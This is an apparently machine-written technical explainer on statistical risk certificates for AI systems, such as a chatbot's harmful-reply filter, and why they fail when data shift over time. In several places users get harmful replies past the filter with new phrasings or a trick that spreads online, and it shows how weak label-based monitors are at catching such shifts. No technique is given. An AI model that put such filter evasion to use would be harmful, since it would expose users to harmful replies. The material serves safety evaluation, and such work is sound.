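# Risk Certification When the Data Distribution Changes Over Time

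## Certifying risk against a fixed distribution

A risk certificate is a statistical guarantee that a system fails no more often than a stated limit. To obtain one, a tester runs the system on a sample of cases, labels each result as a success or a failure, and uses the number of failures to compute an upper bound on the failure rate in the population the sample came from. If the bound is below the limit, the system is certified. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works internally, which makes the method attractive for neural networks, because nobody can determine a network's failure rate by inspecting its weights.

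Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, trace the statistical approach behind risk certification to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which are sets that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability. Related methods have since extended the approach to almost any bounded measure of error, so a developer can certify, for instance, the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses.

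These methods all assume that the cases the system handles in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. This assumption tends to fail some time after the test, because users change, abusers learn, and operators rewrite their rules on what counts as a failure. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on where the calculation uses the assumption.

### A reply filter and its certificate

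Suppose a company puts a filter between its chatbot and the public. The filter reads each reply and either blocks it or lets it through. Human reviewers later judge a sample of the replies, and the filter has failed on any reply that it let through and the reviewers find harmful.

The loss on a case is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the system did. Here it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, though a company could also grade failures by severity and give a rude reply 0.2. The risk is the expected loss under a given distribution of cases, which for a loss of 0 or 1 is the probability of a failure. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial, defines risk the same way, as the average loss over the distribution of the test point. A filter's risk is therefore defined only relative to a distribution of replies.

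Before launch, the company draws 2,000 replies at random from pilot traffic for reviewers to label. The fixed distribution they are drawn from is the reference distribution, P_0. The labelled replies form the calibration set, provided that nobody used them to train the filter. The company also sets in advance a risk limit α, the highest risk that the certificate permits, and an error probability δ, the permitted chance that the procedure issues a false certificate. Here α is 10% and δ is 5%. The reviewers then find 100 failures, an observed rate of 5%.

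Half the limit looks comfortable, but a lucky sample can make a bad filter look good, and the certificate has to put a figure on the luck. Hoeffding's inequality does so for any loss between 0 and 1. Draw n cases independently from one distribution, call the risk under it R and the average loss in the sample R̂. The chance that the sample flatters the system by x or more has a simple ceiling:

P(R̂ ≤ R − x) ≤ exp(−2nx²)

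Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for x gives the margin that the tester must add to the observed rate:

x = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 2.996. Dividing by 2n = 4,000 gives 0.000749, and the square root is 0.0274. The upper bound is therefore 5% plus 2.7 points, or 7.7%. This is below 10%, so the filter passes.

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as a coin toss. The loss of a filter that fails one time in twenty varies much less, and an exact calculation can use this. When each loss is either 0 or 1, the number of failures in 2,000 independent draws follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can compute the probability of 100 or fewer failures for each candidate value of R. At R = 5.5% the probability is about 18%, so the data are only weak evidence against that value.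 At 6.5% it is about 0.3%. The probability equals 5% at R = 5.88%, which is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Bates and colleagues recommend this bound whenever the loss is always 0 or 1.

Graded losses need a different bound because their sum is not binomial. In simulations with a million repetitions per setting, Bates and colleagues found that the textbook normal approximation did not always reach its nominal confidence, especially when the true risk was small and the sample was not large. They recommend a bound due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little. They also show that if a loss has no upper limit, no useful bound exists without further assumptions about the distribution.

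The 5% error probability applies to the procedure used to compute the bound. The filter's risk under P_0 is a fixed number, so the statement that it is "at most 5.9%" is either true or false. Of all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, at most 5% would have produced a bound below the true risk.

### Choosing a threshold from the same data

So far, we have assumed that the filter was fixed before it was tested. In practice, the filter gives each reply a harm score and blocks replies that score above a cut-off, and the company would like to use the calibration data to set that cut-off as well as to test the filter. We denote the decision threshold by λ, scaled so that a higher λ means a stricter filter. The company can't simply choose the laxest λ whose observed failure rate is under 10%, because that search favours thresholds that did well on these 2,000 replies by chance.

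Risk-controlling prediction sets, the method of Bates and colleagues, solve this. The tester computes an upper bound like the ones above for every λ and chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and at every stricter one. The name comes from the original use, in which a model returns a set of possible answers, such as the diagnoses that an MRI scan leaves open, and a larger set is safer. Here, the strictness of the filter takes the place of the size of the set. The chosen threshold has a risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, with no correction needed for the search, provided that the loss never rises as λ rises. The filter satisfies this condition because blocking more replies cannot let more harmful ones through.

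Suppose the company also counts it as a failure when the filter blocks a harmless reply. Tightening the filter now lowers one kind of failure and raises the other, so the condition no longer holds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by treating the choice of λ as a multiple-testing problem. For each of a finite number of candidate thresholds, the null hypothesis is that the threshold's risk exceeds α. The calibration losses give each hypothesis a p-value, which, if the hypothesis is true, falls below any level u with probability at most u. A multiple-testing rule then rejects hypotheses while keeping the probability of any false rejection at or below δ. Every λ whose hypothesis is rejected is certified, and all the certificates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The company can therefore choose among the certified thresholds by any other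 criterion, even one evaluated on the same 2,000 replies.

The multiple-testing rule determines how strict the test of each threshold must be. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so with 50 thresholds each p-value must be 0.001 or less. On 2,000 cases with a 10% limit, an exact binomial p-value is that small only if the threshold produces 159 failures or fewer, while a threshold tested alone could produce up to 177. Fixed sequence testing avoids this stricter requirement. The tester orders the candidates before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that does not pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any order is valid, but a poor order may stop the procedure early and leave good thresholds uncertified.

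Conformal risk control goes back to losses that never rise with λ and aims at a different guarantee. It generalises conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s for attaching to each prediction a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ that satisfies

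(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set at threshold λ, n is the size of the set and B is the largest loss possible, here 1. In effect the tester adds one imaginary case to the calibration set, gives it the worst possible loss, and checks whether the average still respects the limit. For the filter the condition becomes (failures + 1) / 2,001 ≤ 0.10, which permits as many as 199 failures. If no λ satisfies it, the tester falls back on the strictest setting.

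This guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. Under mild conditions (independent cases, and no fixed λ at which a loss has a positive probability of jumping), the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 9.9% in the example, so the rule is only slightly conservative. The guarantee requires the loss to fall as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss without that property for which the same rule lets the expected loss come arbitrarily close to B.

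### What "at most 10%" can mean

Conformal risk control allows up to 199 failures, while the exact binomial rule allows up to 177, because their guarantees differ. Risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the company gets a threshold whose risk is at most α. Conformal risk control guarantees that the risk is at most α on average over the draw of the calibration set and the next case together, so a calibration set that leads to a risk of 9% can offset one that leads to 11%.

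We can easily compute how much this matters for the filter. If the filter's risk changes smoothly with λ, a rule picks a threshold that is too lax exactly when a filter with a true risk of 10% would show no more failures than the rule permits. The binomial distribution gives the probability that this happens.

| Rule, with 2,000 cases and a 10% limit | Most failures permitted | Chance that the chosen threshold has a true risk above 10% |
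|---|---|---|
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, Hoeffding bound | 145 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Learn then Test, 50 thresholds, Bonferroni | 159 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, exact binomial bound | 177 | about 4.5% |
| Conformal risk control | 199 | about 49% |

The company asked for an error probability of one in twenty. Hoeffding's bound gives a much lower error probability, but it requires a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless replies. The exact bound gives an error probability close to one in twenty. Conformal risk control keeps the average risk at 10%, but any particular calibration is about equally likely to land above or below the limit.

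An experiment on medical images shows the same pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in pictures of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for evaluation, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The measured risk averaged 9.87%, consistent with the theorem, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Given that mean and spread, the measured risk must have exceeded 10% in a large minority of the splits, although part of the spread reflects the small evaluation set.

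The high-probability guarantee is more useful to a company that launches one filter using a single calibration set. The guarantee on the average suits someone who is responsible for many systems, each with its own calibration set, and cares about total failures.

### Where the fixed distribution enters

The proof for risk-controlling prediction sets starts from λ_α, the laxest threshold whose risk is within the limit α. Its risk is exactly α because risk changes smoothly with λ. If the rule picks a threshold whose risk is above α, that threshold must be laxer than λ_α. The rule requires the upper bound to lie below α at every setting stricter than the one it picks, so the bound at λ_α must have come out below α even though the true risk there equals α. An upper bound with error probability δ makes this mistake with probability at most δ, so the rule picks a threshold whose risk is above α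 with at most that probability.

R has two meanings in the proof. In Hoeffding's inequality or the binomial calculation, R is the mean of the distribution that produced the calibration losses. In the conclusion, it is the risk of the filter in use. The two are equal only if the calibration data and the data the filter meets in use come from the same distribution. Bates and colleagues name this as the only requirement on where the data come from. The training data can come from anywhere, because the proof treats the model as given.

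Learn then Test also assumes that the calibration and deployment distributions are the same, and this assumption enters through its p-values. A p-value computed from calibration losses is valid only for hypotheses about the risk under the distribution of those losses. The multiple-testing step only combines the p-values, whatever distribution the losses came from, so it adds no further sensitivity to distribution shift.

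Conformal risk control uses a weaker condition, exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

The proof treats the next case's loss as known and defines λ′ as the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with its largest possible value, B, so its threshold is at least λ′. Since losses fall as λ rises, the next case's loss under the actual rule is no larger than its loss at λ′. The value of λ′ doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 cases. Given the unordered collection of cases, exchangeability makes the next case equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is the collection's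 average loss, which is at most α by the definition of λ′.

Only the equal-likelihood step depends on how the data arose. If the first 2,000 replies come from June and the next one from December, a knowledgeable reader could guess which reply is the December one. That reply is then no longer a random member of the collection, and the step fails. MAPIE's *Risk Control*, a documentation page for the standard software library of such methods, lists "an i.i.d. assumption" (independent and identically distributed data) for both risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test.

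As long as the assumption holds, Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and approaches zero as the calibration set grows. With 200,000 cases and the same observed rate of 5%, Hoeffding's bound would be 5.3% and the exact bound 5.1%. A stricter error probability δ widens the margin relatively little, because δ enters only through a logarithm. On the original 2,000 cases, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% widens Hoeffding's margin from 2.7 to 4.2 points, and the filter still passes.

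Bates and colleagues suggest adding cases until the upper bound is within a tenth of the true risk. In their simulations, with δ at 10%, that took about 1,000 cases for a limit of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%. The filter falls somewhat short of this standard, because its upper bound of 5.9% is nearly a fifth more than the observed 5%. Meeting the standard would take between 5,000 and 6,000 replies.

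These formulas do not depend on when the data were collected. If P_0 is fixed, a certificate computed from three-year-old replies is as good as one computed from the same number of replies collected last week, so there is no reason to prefer recent data or to give a certificate an expiry date. The company can also pool cases of different ages. Labelling 2,000 replies a month for three years would give it 72,000 cases and a Hoeffding margin of less than half a percentage point. If it recomputes the bound every month and acts on each result, however, it needs one of the methods that keep a certificate valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

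### Letting the distribution depend on time

Replies arrive one after another, and their distribution can change over time. The case arriving at time t is drawn from a distribution P_t. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between this setting and the static methods. Those methods compute a set of safe thresholds once, from cases drawn from P_0, and operators then rely on it indefinitely. But the cases in use come from P_t, which may change suddenly or gradually in ways that nobody specified beforehand. At each step an input arrives, the system makes its decision, and the label and the loss become known only afterwards. Timans and colleagues also relay an argument that a system that works well ought to change the world around it, so some shift is a sign of success. The filter would be an example if people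 who wanted harmful replies gave up on this chatbot, or found phrasings that get past the filter.

Once P_t can differ from P_0, the single word "risk" covers three quantities. The reference risk, R_0, is the risk under P_0. The current risk, R_t, is the risk under P_t, or the probability that the filter fails on the reply arriving now. The running risk is the average of the current risks from the start of deployment to time t:

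(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t

Suppose traffic is steady and the filter's current risk is 5% for its first 80 days and 15% for the next 20. On day 100, the reference risk is still 5%, the running risk is 7%, and the current risk is 15%. If the limit is 10%, the reference risk and running risk are within it, but users are receiving harmful replies at 1.5 times the permitted rate.

The static certificate bounds the reference risk, and if it was true on the day of launch, it is still true on day 100. But it may not bound the current risk on day 100 if the distribution has changed. If P_t equals P_0 at every step, the current risk always equals the reference risk, as Timans and colleagues note for a stream of independent cases from P_0. The running risk then equals both, so the literature on static certificates could use the single word "risk" for all three.

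The company observes none of the three directly. It sees only the losses on replies that reviewers have labelled. The average of those losses since launch estimates the running risk, with the usual sampling error. It is a poor estimate of the current risk just after that risk has changed, because old cases outnumber new ones.

A distribution can change in several ways. Each case consists of an input, here the reply, and an outcome, here the reviewers' verdict on it. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, but the conditional distribution of outcomes given inputs stays the same (Angelopoulos et al.). Suppose that 90% of replies in the pilot were in English, and that the filter failed on 4% of those and 14% of the rest, which gives the observed 5% overall. If the chatbot then becomes popular abroad and 70% of replies are in other languages, the risk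 rises to 11%, although any given reply would get the same verdict as before. If the tester can work out how much more common each kind of input has become, reweighting the calibration cases can restore a guarantee.

Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 calibration replies were harmful and the filter missed a quarter of them, which gives the 100 failures. A wave of attempted misuse then raises the share of harmful replies from 20% to 50%. The harmful replies look the same as before, so the filter still misses a quarter of them, and the risk rises to 12.5%.

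In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose the company revises its policy so that advice on prescription drug dosage, which reviewers used to pass as harmless, now counts as harmful. The replies are the same and the filter treats them as before, but some that used to count as successes now count as failures. The company needs new labels to detect this, however many unlabelled replies it collects. Covariate shift, by contrast, is visible in unlabelled traffic, and label shift often is too, because more of the replies come to resemble known harmful ones.

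Researchers still publish new static certificates, and some state the limits of their guarantees explicitly. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) certify systems that answer some inputs and decline others. Their certificate jointly bounds the risk on the answered inputs, the share of inputs answered and a measure of usefulness. They state that they do not claim their finite-sample theory is robust to shift, and they call the i.i.d. assumption "hard" because relaxing it would require reworking several steps of the proof.

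Yu and Liu tested the certificate under shift, moving from the image collection ImageNet to a later test set, ImageNet-V2, on which the classifier's accuracy is 10.9 points lower. They saw no violations in ten runs, but by the exact binomial method, this is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The calibration sample was also smaller than their theorem requires. They therefore report the result as an observation about those runs that the guarantee does not cover.

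## Why the certificate fails when the distribution changes

The filter's certificate rests on 100 failures in 2,000 replies. Suppose that 1,800 of those replies answered routine requests, such as questions about opening hours, and 200 answered hard ones, such as long questions that mix medicine and law. The filter failed on 36 of the routine replies (2%) and on 64 of the hard ones (32%). Its risk is the average of these two rates, weighted by how common each kind of request is:

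0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

Some months after launch, word gets round that the chatbot is good with difficult questions, and hard requests grow from 10% of traffic to 30%. The filter still fails on 2% of routine replies and 32% of hard ones, but its risk is now

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32% = 11%

The risk passed the 10% limit when hard requests reached about 27% of traffic.

Now suppose instead that the traffic never changes. The same requests arrive in the same proportions, and the chatbot answers them in the same words. But health authorities find that a common painkiller is dangerous, and reviewers start to mark replies that recommend it as harmful. The filter lets these replies through, as it always has. Failures on routine replies rise from 2% to 8%, and the risk becomes

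0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 32% = 10.4%

In both cases the certificate still holds for P_0. A larger calibration set would not have helped, because it would only have brought the bound closer to the old risk of 5%.

The company can detect the growth in hard requests from unlabelled traffic. It needs only a rule that sorts requests into routine and hard, which it can apply without reviewers. Among 500 requests it expects about 50 hard ones, give or take 7, and after the change it finds about 150. If the failure rate for each kind of request has not changed, the company can also calculate the new risk, which is the idea behind repair by reweighting. The rule has to use a feature that matters, since a company that tracked only the language of requests might see no change. A visible change can also be harmless. For example, if hard requests fell to 5% of traffic, the risk would drop to 3.5%.

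The finding about the painkiller leaves no such trace, because the requests, the replies and the filter's own scores have the same distribution after it as before. An alarm computed from them must go off equally often in both periods. If the company tunes the alarm to a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will still go off only 5% of the time after the finding, even if it uses a million replies.

The company can detect the difference only by collecting new verdicts, and 200 are usually enough to show that the risk has risen. If the risk were still 5%, 200 replies would include 16 or more failures less than 5% of the time. At 10.4%, they would do so about nine times in ten. Showing that the new risk is above the 10% limit is much harder because 10.4% is so close to it. For an 80% chance of success in a test at the 5% level, the company would need about 35,000 verdicts.

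### Why past data cannot bound today's risk

Reviewers judge replies after users have seen them, so even the newest labels are for past replies. Suppose a procedure takes all the data up to midnight, including labels, and returns an upper bound U on today's risk. We want today's risk to be at most U with probability at least 95%, whatever the distributions are.

In a steady history, every reply, including today's, comes from P_0, and the risk is 5%. A broken history is the same until midnight. Then a trick for getting harmful replies past the filter spreads online and raises today's risk to 60%.

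To be correct in the broken history, U must be at least 60% with probability at least 95%. But U depends only on data from before midnight, which have the same distribution in both histories, so U is also at least 60% with probability at least 95% in the steady history. The same argument works for any figure up to 100%. A bound on the current risk that holds without any assumption is therefore nearly always useless, even for a filter whose traffic has not changed.

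A pass-or-fail certificate has the same problem. With a true risk of 5%, the exact binomial rule passes the filter almost every time. It passes it just as often in the broken history, where a certificate for today's risk would be false. The 5% error probability doesn't protect against this, because it only covers bad luck in sampling from P_0.

Today's unlabelled replies give only a weak bound on the risk. The filter can fail only on replies it lets through, so if it blocks 20% of today's replies, the risk is at most 80%. To show that the risk is below 80%, the company needs to know something about today's verdicts.

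A change in the distribution affects the running risk less, because the running risk is an average over days that have mostly already happened. After 99 days at 5%, one more day can raise the average to at most 5.95%, even if the risk that day is 100%.

A useful bound on the current risk therefore needs an assumption that links today's distribution to the data. The static certificate uses the strongest such assumption, P_t = P_0. A company could instead assume that only the mix of requests changes, or that the distribution moves by at most Δ per day. The broken history is extreme, and a company may reasonably ignore it, but doing so is also an assumption, which the company cannot test with data from before midnight.

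### A stale certificate in a controlled experiment

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created both kinds of change. They studied selective predictors, which answer when they are confident and otherwise abstain. In this experiment, the predictor sorts requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. Its certificate uses the same exact binomial bound as the filter's, with a target precision of 0.90. This means at least 90% of its answers should be correct, which is a risk limit of 10% in the terms used here.

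The experiments used five trained models, with 30 repetitions each, and eleven scenarios fixed in advance. Some scenarios create label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the model's categories, without changing each type of request. Other scenarios keep the requests the same but turn a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors, much as the painkiller finding turned acceptable replies into harmful ones.

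Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original evaluation pool. When their share rose to 30%, the old policy's precision fell to 0.753. About one answer in four was wrong, compared with the one in ten allowed under the certificate.

Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new shares brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When a classifier estimated the shares instead, the system answered 68.7% of requests at a precision of 0.867, which is below the target.

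Reweighting can't correct for the other kind of change. Priye and colleagues point out that comparing old inputs with new ones gives no information about how to adjust the certificate if their distribution is the same. When they turned 5% of the confident, correct answers into errors, recalibration on new labels restored precision to 0.913, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, none of the repeated runs produced a certificate, so the system abstained on every request.

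Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labels 5% of traffic and checks two signals at 40 points in time, with a Bonferroni correction for the repeated checks. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time. They do not make clear whether all 2,000 probes are labeled. If 5% are, the monitor has 100 labels, and the change adds two or three errors among them, which are very hard to distinguish from chance. Some sequential monitors use labels more efficiently, but no monitor can undo the errors made before it raises an alarm.

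The experiment uses a single dataset and artificial shifts. The added errors fall on confident answers, which are the ones the system gives to users, so this is a harsh version of concept shift. The results show how badly a certificate can fail, but not how often or how quickly this happens in practice.

### How fast detectors have decayed

Data ordered by time give some idea of how fast the distribution changes. Detectors of AI-generated images make a good test case, because a detector can stay fixed while the image generators improve.

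In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected images from posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. They matched 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 by year with equal numbers of real images that had appeared with misleading captions. They then tested three specialised detectors and three general models that can interpret pictures, all unmodified.

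All six caught a smaller share of AI-generated images over time. The drop between early 2023 and late 2025 ranged from about 16 to 36 percentage points.

| System | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

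Suppose a company had tested RINE on 1,000 AI-generated images from early 2023. At the observed miss rate of 25.3%, the exact binomial upper bound on the miss rate would have been just under 28%. By late 2025, RINE's miss rate was 61%.

The rate at which the systems mistook real images for AI-generated ones stayed fairly stable. For the same detector, a certificate for false alarms might well have held over these three years, while one for missed images would have failed. An operator without labels can also mistake this pattern for a fall in the number of AI-generated images, because a detector that misses more of them flags fewer images. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) similarly notes that the gap can grow unnoticed when the detector stays fixed and the threat changes.

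Some of the measured decline may have other causes. Chrysidis and colleagues note that the general models may have seen some of the test images in training. If that is more common for older images, it would inflate the early scores. The labels are also imperfect. They come from keywords in the notes and a model's judgement, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the AI-generated labels. But the specialised detectors, which kept their original weights, declined the most.

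Some of the changes were sudden. Chrysidis and colleagues found that surges in flagged AI-generated images often coincided with the release of major generators or their arrival in free products. Any assumed maximum drift rate has to allow for such jumps.

Another comparison appears to show a much milder decline in performance. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports results for five detectors trained on the same data and tested on 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. For the worst-affected detector, AUC was 5.9 points lower on the newest 14 generators than on all 33. It was no lower for SPAI, which Chrysidis and colleagues also tested.

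Part of the difference arises because the average over all 33 generators includes the newest 14. If each generator has equal weight, the average for the 19 older generators can be calculated from the reported figures, and the largest drop from old to new is about 10 points. AUC also differs from a miss rate because it depends only on how the detector ranks images, not on the threshold. If new AI-generated images score lower than old ones but still higher than most real images, AUC barely changes, even though many of the new images fall below a fixed threshold and are missed.

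*Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of SPAI trained on social-media images had an AUC of 90% on images from 19 recent generators, but an accuracy of only 64.7% at the standard threshold of 0.5. A certificate applies to a system with a particular threshold, so the relevant figure is the miss rate at that threshold. The high AUC suggests that resetting the threshold could recover much of the lost accuracy.

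Retraining can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Pantsios and colleagues simulated four quarterly updates of RINE through 2025, each time adding images from new generators and from fact-checking articles. The first update raised accuracy on the recent generators by 11.1 points, and all four together raised it by 20.1 points, although the third lowered it slightly. *AI-GenBench* (2025) turns this kind of test into a benchmark. It divides 36 generators into nine periods, trains a detector on the generators released so far, and tests it on those from the next period.

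### Changes in the model

In the examples before the discussion of retraining, the model stayed fixed while the data changed. But risk also depends on the model, and deployed models often change without much notice.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes several sources of instability in products built on language models. Two of these, data drift and concept drift, correspond roughly to covariate shift and concept shift. The product can also change when the supplier releases a new model version, a developer edits a prompt template, or someone updates the documents the product searches. Zhou notes that these changes can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the surrounding application code.

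If the filter changes but the traffic does not, the company can reuse its 2,000 labelled replies. A reviewer's verdict concerns the reply, so it stays valid whichever filter the company runs. The company can run the new filter on the old replies, count the failures and compute a new bound, provided that nobody used those replies to train or select the new filter. Repeating this after each model update brings further complications. If the traffic has changed, the company can't reuse the old replies this way, because they no longer represent the traffic the filter receives.

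The company can also use the old replies to find out which kind of change has occurred. If failures rise, it can run the filter on them again and compare the scores with those from launch. If the scores match, the filter is probably the same and the cause lies in the data or the verdicts. If they differ, someone has changed the filter.

Whether a change counts as a change of model or a change of data depends on which component has the certificate. If the filter has the certificate and the company upgrades its chatbot, the upgrade is a change of data, because the unchanged filter now receives different replies to screen.

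### Shift that the system itself causes

Changing the filter can also change the data. When a stricter filter blocks a reply, some users rephrase their request until an answer gets through. The replies the company collected under the old threshold include few answers to such rephrased requests, so they make the stricter filter look safer than it will be.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the study of this effect in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, bring it into risk certification. They write D(λ) for the distribution that results when the threshold λ is in use. This gives two versions of the risk:

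- R(λ, λ′) is the risk of threshold λ′ on the data that arise while λ is in use.
- R(λ′, λ′) is the risk of threshold λ′ on the data that arise once λ′ itself is in use.

Calibration data collected under λ can only estimate R(λ, λ′), but the company needs to control R(λ′, λ′). Collecting more data from D(λ) or using a better bound does not solve this problem.

Li and colleagues limit how strongly people can react by assuming that a change in the deployed threshold moves the distribution of losses by at most γ times the size of the change. They measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, which for losses of 0 or 1 is the difference between the failure rates before and after the change. With γ = 0.3, for example, moving the deployed threshold by 0.1 can change the failure rate at any given λ′ by at most 3 percentage points.

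Their procedure starts from a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, such as blocking every reply, and relaxes it in steps. At each step the company collects n labelled cases under the current threshold λ and looks for the laxest threshold λ′ that satisfies

R̂(λ, λ′) + c + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α

R̂(λ, λ′) is the average loss that λ′ would have had on these cases, and c is a margin for sampling error. The last term accounts for how people react. The company must choose τ to be at least γ. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to be worth taking.

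Suppose the filter currently runs at λ = 0.80, τ is 0.3, and the company allows for up to 20 steps with 2,000 replies each. With δ at 5% for the whole process, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.1 points. If the filter would have failed on 4% of replies at 0.70, the total is 4 + 4.1 + 3 = 11.1%, which is over the limit. If it would have failed on 3.5% at 0.75, the total is 3.5 + 4.1 + 1.5 = 9.1%, so the company can lower the threshold to 0.75. It then collects new replies and repeats the calculation.

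Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the procedure uses has a risk of at most α. The final threshold's risk is also within a chosen tolerance of α, so the procedure does not stay needlessly strict. The proof requires the loss to be continuous in λ and never increase with λ, though they say it extends to discontinuous losses.

The researchers tested the procedure on credit data with simulated behaviour. Applicants could lower their predicted chance of default by 0.3 whenever that was enough to win automatic approval. With a risk limit of 30% and 2,000 cases per step, the procedure kept the risk within the limit when τ was at least γ, and also for some smaller values of τ. This supports the theorem but is weak evidence about real applicants, because the researchers wrote the rule for how applicants react and could check γ directly.

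In practice γ is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. The argument from two histories requires this kind of assumption. The guarantee also covers only reactions to the threshold, so it no longer applies if traffic changes for outside reasons between steps.

### An electricity grid that outgrows its certificate

In a power grid, a new controller's own decisions can invalidate a certificate. Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the network to keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a transmission line. To check a planned operating state exactly, an operator has to simulate every credible line outage in full. This is slow, so operators score the outages with a fast approximation and skip the full simulation for those that look safe.

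*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) examines what happens when an operator uses historical data to set the cut-off for skipping outages. The risk is the share of skipped outages that would overload a line, and its limit is 15%, with an error probability of 10%.

The main test of a controller's effect used a standard model grid with 300 nodes and historical data from an operator who shares out generation proportionally. The new controller minimises cost and ignores possible outages. For the same demand, it chooses operating states in which 61% of outages would overload a line, compared with 30% under the old operator. The historical certificate then failed, with overloads in 16.6% of the skipped outages, slightly above the limit. When Manoharan raised the load on two other model grids, historical thresholds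 gave much higher rates, between 50% and 86%. On one of these grids, in a group of outages that would all have caused an overload, the approximation showed none for 97% of those it scored, so no cut-off on its scores can separate the safe outages from the dangerous ones.

Manoharan's remedy is to collect new calibration data for every operating state:

1. Score all the outages with the cheap approximation.
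2. Draw a random sample of outages, called the audit, and simulate these in full.
3. Use the audit to find the highest cut-off that passes, by fixed sequence testing with the exact binomial bound.
4. Simulate every outage that scores above the cut-off, and skip the rest.

With probability at least 90%, at most 15% of the outages below the cut-off would overload a line. This holds for any controller and any approximation, however poor. The proof treats the current list of outages as a fixed population, and the only randomness comes from the audit. Yesterday's grid doesn't have to resemble today's, because the proof uses no data from yesterday.

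The guarantee covers all outages below the cut-off, including those in the audit. For unsimulated outages, the bound is somewhat looser, at α/(1 − f), where f is the audited share of those below the cut-off. If a fifth are audited, the bound is 18.8%. The guarantee applies to a rate, so an individual skipped outage can still be dangerous. Manoharan presents the method as a supplement where the rules require checking every outage.

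Under the cost-minimising controller, the audited method reduced the overload rate among skipped outages to 4.3%. But it needed 84% of the full simulations, a saving of only 16%, compared with 29% to 75% for a single operating state in the tests without a new controller. A poor approximation thus increases computing time but leaves the guarantee intact. In a separate test on 1,360 groups of outages from a 118-node grid, the overload rate exceeded the limit in 5.8% of groups, within the permitted 10%.

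The argument from two histories doesn't apply to the audit, because the audit's labels come from the present population and are collected before anyone acts on the result. This is possible on the 300-node grid because a full simulation takes about 12 milliseconds. An audit of the reply filter could be small, since 29 replies would be enough to certify a 10% limit at δ = 5% if none of them were failures. But a live chatbot can't hold back its replies until reviewers have judged a sample, so users have already read the replies by the time the company has its labels.

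## Certificates that allow for a stated departure from the reference

A company that cannot label today's replies in time can still use its 2,000 old labels if it states how today's distribution may differ from P_0. It might state that only the mix of requests has changed, or give a maximum size for the change without specifying its kind. A more specific statement gives a tighter bound, but the bound fails if the statement is wrong.

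### Reweighting the calibration cases

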